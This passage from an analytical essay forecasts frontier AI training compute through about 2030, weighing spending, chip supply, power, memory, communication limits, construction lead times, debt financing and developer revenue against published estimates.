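The last cause of growth is lower numerical precision. A computer can store each of a model's numbers in 16 bits or, less exactly, in 8. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and roughly twice as many 8-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8 bits can double the FLOP in a training run without buying more chips. This growth is limited, because going from 16 bits to 1 takes only four halvings. Counts that mix 16-bit and 8-bit operations also overstate growth, because an 8-bit operation is worth less than a 16-bit one.

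| Cause | Recent contribution | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | about 2-fold a year | Only while budgets keep multiplying |
| Better price-performance | 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year | Yes, with each new chip generation so far |
| Leading developers' larger share of the world's chips | about 1.3-fold a year | No, it ends when they use most of the supply |
| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold a year | No, the limit is near nine months, around 2027 |
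| Lower numerical precision | up to 2-fold per halving | No, each halving happens once |

The rows overlap, so they should not all be multiplied together. For example, a developer gets a larger share of the world's chips mostly by outspending others, so the chip-share row measures, from the supply side, part of the same growth as the spending row.

### What happens when spending stops rising

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) uses this kind of split to estimate how sharply compute growth would slow if budgets stopped increasing. The estimate is based on the largest training system of each generation. It counts only 16-bit operations and assumes that training runs last 3.5 months and use 40% of the chips' peak speed, so it leaves out any gain from longer runs or lower precision.

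| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | FLOP in one run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | not specified | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

Computing speed rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost grows 2.35-fold a year and price-performance 1.42-fold. If speed keeps growing 3.55-fold a year, in 2028 it will be 3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000 times that of 2022. Another two years at that pace would require a $770 billion system, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay for unless AI has become far more capable by then. If spending stays flat from 2028, speed grows only as fast as price-performance, at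 1.4-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years rather than six, ending in about 2050.

The 2026 row has held up well. It describes the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's June 2026 list showed 510,000 there in May, with 1 million planned for November. The 2028 row implies about 15 million H100-equivalents, which looks harder to reach because it is four times what Meta plans for Hyperion at the start of that year. A developer would have to link several sites or complete a much larger one during 2028.

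One commenter replied that the calculation exaggerates the slowdown, and broke growth down by chip supply instead of spending. Training compute is then the product of performance per square millimetre of chip, the area of chips produced, the share of those chips used in one run, and the length of the run. For the late 2020s, the commenter estimated annual growth of 1.35-fold in performance, 1.65-fold in production and 1.5-fold in share, or about 3.3-fold in total, which is close to the figure from spending. Later, the commenter expected the share to stop rising and the need for new factories to limit production. Production and chip design would still improve, by 1.3-fold and 1.2-fold a year, for a total of 1.56-fold. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

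The commenter suspected that the two methods gave different results partly because chip designers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped rising so fast, making compute cheaper. Nesov answered that removing the avoidable margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three and could happen only once.

Nesov did revise the assumption of flat spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If companies grew similarly over the next 25 years, they could afford a training system of about $840 billion in 2050, six times the 2028 figure, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come sooner, in about 2045. Spread evenly, spending would grow about 1.1-fold a year, and 1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55, almost exactly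 the commenter's rate. Nesov, however, expected spending to crash in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower base.

Both sides adjusted rough guesses until they agreed on 1.55, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Another participant noted that, in both versions, price-performance may slow if spending on AI chips levels off, because chip makers pay for research out of their sales. Nesov accepted that this would make the slowdown worse, but noted that the historical trend had continued despite many specific reasons to expect it to end. A careful forecaster would vary the 1.4-fold assumption, including to lower values.

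For forecasts of when AI will complete month-long software tasks, the timing of the slowdown matters more than the choice between 1.4 and 1.56. Nesov's slowdown begins around 2028 or 2029, about when METR's trend line reaches tasks that take a working month, so it would barely change that date. If those tasks turned out to need a few more doublings than the trend implies, the slowdown would delay them much more, because the extra doublings would fall in the years of slow growth.

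## Checking power, chips, memory and communication limits

Growth in compute can also stop while investors are still willing to pay for it. Developers may not get enough electricity, processors or memory, or their chips may exchange data too slowly to train one model together. Readers can check a forecast against such a limit by working out the largest training run that the limit allows and comparing it with the run that the forecast requires.

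### From a supply limit to a largest run

For electricity, the conversion is

training FLOP = power × operations per joule × utilisation × duration

where power is the number of watts a developer can devote to one run, and a joule is one watt for one second. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, shows how it works. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips, each needing up to 1,700 watts including supporting hardware and cooling, or 27 megawatts (MW) in all. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is 5.9 × 10¹¹ per joule. With a utilisation of 40%, the formula gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the actual run. The same formula works for a chip shortage if the number of chips and the speed of each replace the first two terms.

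In August 2024 Epoch AI made such calculations for 2030 in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by then. That is roughly where fourfold annual growth would lead. Its ranges for hardware were:

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
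| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Data links between those sites | 4–20 petabits a second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in training) | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run has to fit within all the limits at once. If three independent limits each had an 80% chance of allowing it, all three would allow it about 51% of the time (0.8³). Real shortages are not independent, because companies that invest heavily in chips also invest in power, so Epoch AI built correlations into its simulation. Even so, the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies in the middle of the multi-site power range on a logarithmic scale. If that range is roughly symmetrical, about half of the power outcomes fall short of that figure. Epoch AI describes its supply estimates as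 conservative, which is a reason to put the odds of reaching it somewhat higher.

### The power example, and what happens if a saving fails

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI expected three savings to keep power from growing as much:

- Chips become about 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, improving 1.28-fold a year.
- Developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the operations per joule.
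- Runs become 3 times as long, so the same work needs a third of the power.

Together the savings are 4 × 2 × 3 = 24-fold. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 GW. San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average.

Each saving is itself an assumption about growth. The table shows what happens if one fails and the others hold. The last column converts the smaller run into a delay, assuming that the power supply stays at 6 GW and training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

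| Case | Total saving | Power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Largest run on 6 GW | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 24-fold | 6 GW | 2 × 10²⁹ | none |
| Chips get no more efficient | 6-fold | 23 GW | 5 × 10²⁸ | 12 months |
| Training stays at 16 bits | 12-fold | 11 GW | 10²⁹ | 6 months |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 8-fold | 17 GW | 7 × 10²⁸ | 9 to 10 months |

The savings could also be larger. In later work with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved 40% a year. Six years at that rate would make them 7.5 times as efficient and cut the requirement to about 3 GW.

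The joint work estimated that the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW of power. Demand could reach the upper end mainly because runs may stop getting longer, in which case developers would need more chips running at once to keep compute growing. The simple example also gives a high figure, 17 GW, without longer runs. The 4-to-16 GW range is a forecast of demand and is not evidence that enough electricity will be available. Epoch AI did not model the limits on supply in detail and warned that so much growth might not be feasible by 2030.

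To estimate supply, the 2024 study started with the total capacity of US data centres, about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get 8 GW.

This result is sensitive to the growth rate because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. At 10% total growth a year, about 11 GW would remain for AI and 3 GW for the run. At 20%, the run would get about 15 GW. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers paid for all the power plants themselves, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. It therefore worried more about grid connections, transmission lines and permits than about price.

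### Packaging, memory and lithography

Making AI chips depends on three specialised steps. Lithography machines print circuits onto wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the HBM into one unit.

In 2024 Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks. TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's processors, planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026, and much of the growth in HBM came from factory capacity that had made DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Wafers were plentiful by comparison, since 2 million H100s needed about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Epoch AI projected that production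 of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year.

So far, chip production has kept up with what the 2030 run requires. That run would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as chip makers had sold in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If one developer could use 20% of the world's stock for the run, the stock would have to reach 100 million. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that installed capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would pass 100 million around the end of 2027. The 20% share is generous, though, because the same report put the share of a frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity. If that share never rose, the stock would have to reach 800 million, which would take until the spring of 2030.

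Both dates assume that production can keep growing at its recent pace, but some of that growth comes from diverting supply from other products. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin estimated that the number of working lithography machines was growing only 20% a year. AI chip production can grow faster than that as long as manufacturers keep shifting capacity away from phones, game consoles and ordinary computers.

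Suppose AI chips took 5% of advanced chip production in 2024 and the number made doubled every year, while total production grew 20% a year. AI's share would grow 1.67-fold a year (2 / 1.2), reaching 64% in 2029 and 100% during 2030. After that, AI chip production could grow only 20% a year. If each year's chips were also 44% faster than the last, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, growth in the computing capacity produced each year would fall from 2.9-fold to 1.7-fold. That is a little above the 1.56-fold growth that the two sides of the debate about spending settled on. Wiblin also expects the boost from diverting production to AI to end around 2030, for both processors and memory. More lithography machines or better use of existing ones would soften the slowdown if they raised total production.

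### Memory shortages and rising rents

The memory available for diversion may run out sooner. *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (Uko, 2026) reports a forecast for 2027 by the head of Apacer, a company that builds memory modules from other firms' chips. If supply fell by 70% two years in a row, only 9% of the original amount would be left to divert. However, Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory, so it stood to gain if buyers expected a shortage.

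The same caution applies to the head of SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, who expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of the decade (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026).

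According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Dell* (2026), the server maker Dell had a backlog of about $95 billion in AI server orders in October 2026, and memory supply directly limited how fast it could fill them. A server needs both HBM for its AI chips and DRAM for its other processors, so a shortage of either can delay it. New memory factories may not reach full capacity until 2029 or 2030.

Others expect a memory glut. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, described investors' fears that AI spending would lead memory makers to overbuild, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raised the risk of overcapacity. A forecaster could reasonably assume that memory will stay scarce through 2027 and treat 2028 as uncertain. Forecasting a shortage through 2030 because one exists today would be another no-change assumption.

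Rents for old chips also point to scarcity. The price of a given amount of compute had fallen about 30% a year over the past decade, but Wiblin reported that the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. That left it slightly higher than two years earlier, even though much better chips were available. Demand had evidently outgrown supply, but the rise doesn't show which input was short. An installed H100 already has its memory, packaging and power connection, so a shortage of any of these for new chips would make it more valuable.

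### How communication limits a single run

Even with unlimited chips and power, a single training run can grow only so far before its chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled this limit for three-month runs in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers split into blocks and spread over many chips. Multiplying two blocks with sides of length n takes about n³ operations but requires moving only about n² numbers. If developers use more chips and halve the sides of each block, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so data movement per operation doubles. If they keep shrinking the blocks, the connections eventually cannot keep up.

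Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with 2024 technology, data movement begins to lower hardware utilisation noticeably in training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. They expected the largest runs to reach that size in about three years, or late 2027, if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Larger runs would still be possible, but less efficient. Specialised high-bandwidth connections that already existed could raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

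The harder limit is the latency wall. Each layer of a model needs the output of the one before. In the usual training method, each batch of tokens also can't be processed until the previous batch has updated the parameters. Extra chips can speed up the work within a layer or batch but cannot remove these delays.

For example, suppose a model has 1,000 layers and each adds 120 microseconds of delay per batch, a figure that Epoch AI used in 2024 for chips within one server. Each batch then takes at least 0.12 seconds, so a nine-month training run has time for about 200 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the maximum training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, is about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. In one of Epoch AI's examples, communication between servers raised the delay to 400 microseconds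 per layer and lowered the maximum to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month training run. This seems stricter than Epoch AI's range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, and much of the difference comes from the length of the run. A longer run allows more tokens and a larger model, although a larger model usually has more layers and so takes longer per batch. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameters and batch size stays the same, the maximum compute grows with the run's duration to the power 1.5. Tripling the run to nine months therefore raises the limit about fivefold, to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would raise it further, but nobody knows how far developers can go with either without making training less effective.

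When a training run is spread over distant sites, the volume of data sent between them limits it more than the distance does. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining US data centres. Signals would take about 0.11 seconds per batch to synchronise the sites, and this delay alone would still allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single 2024 network switch would take about 5 seconds per batch and cap the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can raise that cap by installing more switches and fibre, at modest cost compared with the chips.

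### Power sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists one site above a gigawatt in November 2026, the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. It has about 1,037 MW of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment, excluding cooling. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene is third with 824 MW. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2,263 MW in mid-2028. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

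The 2024 power example implies that the largest run's power demand will grow from 27 MW in mid-2024 to nearly 6 GW in mid-2030, or about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would need a little over 200 MW in late 2026. New Carlisle has about 1.2 GW including cooling, more than five times as much. Fairwater's 2.7 GW would be nearly three times what the largest run would need in mid-2028. Power at single sites is therefore growing ahead of this path, although developers seldom devote a whole site to one run.

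The lead may not last. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, but the three sites due to set records in 2028 have about half the power that this trend implies. A trend line fitted to past and planned sites, with a break where growth slows, rises 1.5-fold a year after the break. If the record grew at that rate from Fairwater's level, it would reach about 6 GW in mid-2030, just enough for the training run in the 2024 study and too little for most of the 4-to-16 GW range. At the older rate, it would reach about 14 GW. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the past trend consists of only six records and Epoch AI's estimates of each site's power and opening date are uncertain.

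The record for computing capacity at a single site may pause separately. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when large sites in Iowa and Louisiana would start to bring the record back to trend. Its September data make the pause less certain, because they show Colossus 2 growing to 1,531 MW by February 2027. If SpaceXAI fills the new space with chips on time, the record will rise sooner. Even while the record doesn't rise, developers can keep adding compute at other sites.

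Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted more than 23 GW of data centre capacity under construction worldwide, far more than these few sites contain. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would rely entirely on their own power generation. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but developers still have to get the generators and fuel.

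### Which limit binds now

Memory appears to be the tightest constraint in late 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked power first and chip manufacturing second, though it named high-bandwidth memory as one of the main bottlenecks in chip production. That order looks wrong for today, but the ranking was for 2030 and may still prove right. Memory makers are building factories that should be running by then, while the sites planned for 2028 suggest growth in power may slow. Lithography could also become a tighter constraint than memory or power if AI uses up the supply it can divert from other products.

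Training compute can stay on trend despite today's shortage. Buyers want more servers than Dell can deliver, largely because demand for AI services has grown so rapidly. But the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast enough to support the training run that the 2024 study projected. The shortage can still slow training if developers use scarce chips to serve customers instead.

| Constraint | Status in late 2026 | When it could slow the largest runs |
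|---|---|---|
| Memory | Short; delays server deliveries | Now until about 2028, perhaps longer |
| Power | Largest sites ahead of the 2024 path | Around 2030, if site growth slows to 1.5-fold a year |
| Lithography | Hidden by diversion from other products | Around 2030 |
| Data movement | A cost, not a ceiling | Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, from about 2027 or 2028 |
| Latency | Far off | Above about 10³¹ FLOP, in the 2030s |

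### Feasible does not mean likely

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how large a training run developers could carry out if they chose to. It put the cost of the chips and buildings for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at hundreds of billions of dollars, but largely left aside whether developers would invest that much. If, for example, there were a 70% chance that hardware would allow such a run and a 60% chance that developers would then attempt it, the chance of both would be 42%. *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation alongside chip and energy shortages as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

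These limits weaken the hidden compute assumption behind the forecast of month-long software tasks by 2029, but they don't rule it out. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Llama 3.1 405B's level in mid-2024, a run in mid-2029 would use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, toward the low end of the 2024 study's feasible range for 2030. Data movement would make such a run somewhat less efficient, but neither power nor latency clearly rules it out. The memory shortage matters more for this forecast because the time-horizon trend has followed developers' total compute rather than the size of their largest run. The shortage is also likely to be worst in 2027, when the time horizon must still double several times to reach month-long tasks.

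## Checking money and construction times

Someone has to pay for a training system before it earns anything, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. If budgets stopped growing, better price-performance would soon be almost the only source of growth, because longer training runs and larger shares of the world's chips can contribute for only a few more years.

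Spending depends on how much investors expect AI to earn, and they change their minds as results come in. Unlike power or memory, spending has no physical limit that a forecaster can look up.

### What continued growth would cost

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a frontier training system at $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs keep growing 2.35-fold a year, such a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. That growth rate comes from a single comparison between the systems of 2024 and 2026. Nesov called the 2028 figure "borderline plausible".

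Companies paid for the 2026 step, and probably spent more than Nesov expected. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Abilene had 824 MW of computing equipment in November 2026, or about 1 GW with cooling, so it would have cost $31–38 billion at that price. The largest site planned for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would cost $86–103 billion, which is 60% to 75% of Nesov's figure for that year. At the same price per gigawatt, a $770 billion system would need about 20 GW.

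Headline spending commitments can make the 2030 figure look closer than it is. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These payments run over about two decades and cover serving customers as well as training. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, only slightly above Anthropic's existing compute spending rate of $40 billion a year. The actual payments may be larger in the early years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments outside the total.

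### The lead-time argument

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow even if investors could afford much more. Because AI's returns are uncertain, investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. If they were certain of the returns, they might pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

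How long investors wait for results depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a new model to having it in use. Bigger expansions have longer lead times because they require slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
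| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps, so Edelman and Ho estimate that each step adds about a year. The chip factories are the weakest part of this estimate because AI developers don't build them, and a manufacturer such as TSMC can start on a new factory before any particular developer decides to expand.

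The argument is about a developer's total stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training.

### Checking the 2035 date

For example, Edelman and Ho valued OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion and expected it to grow 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, so OpenAI would reach it in ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years, around the end of 2030. They rounded this to 2030 and estimated that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

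One extra year per tenfold step does not produce a five-year delay. Growing 67-fold takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, which would move the date from 2030 to about 2032. Edelman and Ho explain that the delays accumulate, but the result depends on what a forecaster adds up. With two full steps, the possibilities are:

| What each step adds | Total delay | Date for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 + 1 = 2 years | 2032 |
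| All the increase in lead time since the start | 1 + 2 = 3 years | 2033 |
| The whole lead time at that scale | 2 + 3 = 5 years | 2035 |

The 2035 date follows only if investors wait out the full lead time at each step, about two years at today's scale and three at the next, on top of the time normal growth takes. Adding the full lead time counts some of the waiting twice. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when new data centres took one to two years to build, so that growth rate already includes delays of that length. Only the increase in lead time should slow growth further, so the argument better supports 2032 or 2033 than 2035.

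The delay per step is also uncertain. Edelman and Ho first put it at around a year, but later in the article they treat eight months as their estimate and four months as a plausible alternative. At eight months per step, the simplest version of the calculation gives 2031.

### Have construction times grown?

Edelman and Ho raised several objections to their own argument. Investors might learn to predict returns before a product is finished, for example from tests that track economic value more closely. Builders can also work faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes about two years. Governments could pay to speed up construction, developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and robots might eventually do some of the building. Edelman and Ho still expected lead times to grow enough to cause a slowdown.

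Later evidence is mixed. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described the largest as going from empty land to operation in under two years. That is faster than the table implies, but Epoch AI counts only from the first visible land clearing or construction until a site first draws power. This leaves out any earlier planning, fundraising and permitting, as well as the time needed to train a model afterward.

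Meta's Hyperion site is a more direct test. In 2025, Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected completion in late 2027 or early 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of the site, but if the newer one is right, Meta will have cut about two years from the expected lead time.

Delays still hold back spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, noted that Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

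A single developer can avoid the wait by renting data centres that already exist. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. This is expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which its share-sale filing described as costing "significantly more" than long-term ones. Developers as a group cannot avoid the wait this way, because the chips one developer rents are no longer available to the others.

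### Spending since the argument appeared

If each tenfold increase takes an extra year, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.8-fold. Spending on compute has instead grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* put OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

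These figures are evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but not against a later one. Some of the data centres that opened in 2026 were under construction before Edelman and Ho wrote, and developers also increased their compute by taking over a larger share of existing capacity. Once there is no more existing capacity to take over, Epoch AI calculates, fourfold growth in their compute would require the world's capital spending on AI (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment) to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects much slower growth. It forecasts that nine large cloud companies will raise their total capital spending by 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

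The cloud companies can no longer pay for such growth out of their earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Spending was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, so on those trends spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expected this to happen at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

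Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and payments for chip inventory, so it may overstate the trend. Over the previous 12 months, the three companies and Microsoft together had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier.

If both trends continued, spending would soon far exceed cash flow. If each were $800 billion a year when they crossed, a year later the companies would spend $1,360 billion and take in $984 billion, leaving about $380 billion a year to raise from outside or take from savings. After two years the gap would be $1.1 trillion, nearly half of their capital spending. The companies have begun to raise money from outside. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet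 raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

The assumption that money would run short in 2026 has done badly so far. Wall Street's average forecast of AI capital spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Extending the trend worked better, at least over a short period. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports first-quarter spending of $156.1 billion, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February.

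### Will lenders pay before revenue arrives?

Anthropic's expansion suggests that investors don't always wait for returns. In November 2025, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing this expansion, much of it arranged in early 2026 before Anthropic's revenue surged.

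About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that protection, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if the company renting them for Anthropic stops paying.

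Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages, each of which depends on the delivery of equipment. The stages resemble the step-by-step investment that Edelman and Ho described, but they don't require evidence that earlier equipment made money. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* described a second deal with the same structure, worth $36 billion, though its terms were still preliminary.

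The arrangement is less secure than the size of the loans suggests. Google and Broadcom make the debt safer because they have other income, but both depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell sharply, they would have to pay Anthropic's lenders just as their own AI sales were shrinking. Their support also has to grow with the loans. Broadcom and two investment firms hope to use the same model to finance more than 20 GW of capacity for several AI developers through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost about $760 billion, roughly the price of one training system in 2030 on Nesov's path.

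Shareholders were willing to pay too. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58–64 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the sale two days later covered 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion. If Anthropic's compute spending started at $40 billion a year and kept growing fourfold annually, $81 billion would cover slightly less than one year, so most of the money for continued growth has to come from customers.

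### Revenue in late 2026

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculated that combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The combined figure is somewhat inconsistent because Anthropic counts the full price customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Growth has slowed since then. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, to $17 billion, after rising 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold a year, enough to keep up with fourfold growth in compute spending. At 20% a quarter, it would only double in a year, and Anthropic would need ever more outside money.

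OpenAI may already have this problem. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is too short to establish a trend. But the company had committed to spend about the same amount on compute in 2026. If it tripled that spending again in 2027 while its revenue stayed flat, it would have to raise at least $100 billion from investors and lenders that year.

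### Writing a spending assumption as a condition

Nesov predicts a slowdown only if AI fails to become a transformative commercial success. To make such a condition testable, a forecaster has to replace "success" with an amount of revenue and a date.

A forecaster can estimate the amount by starting from the price of the training system. Suppose a developer pays for the system over five years at 6% interest, close to the terms of Anthropic's chip lease. Suppose the system accounts for a third of the developer's compute spending, and compute spending equals 60% of revenue, about the ratio at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

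| | 2028 system | 2030 system |
|---|---|---|
| Price on Nesov's path | $140 billion | $770 billion |
| Yearly payments | $33 billion | $183 billion |
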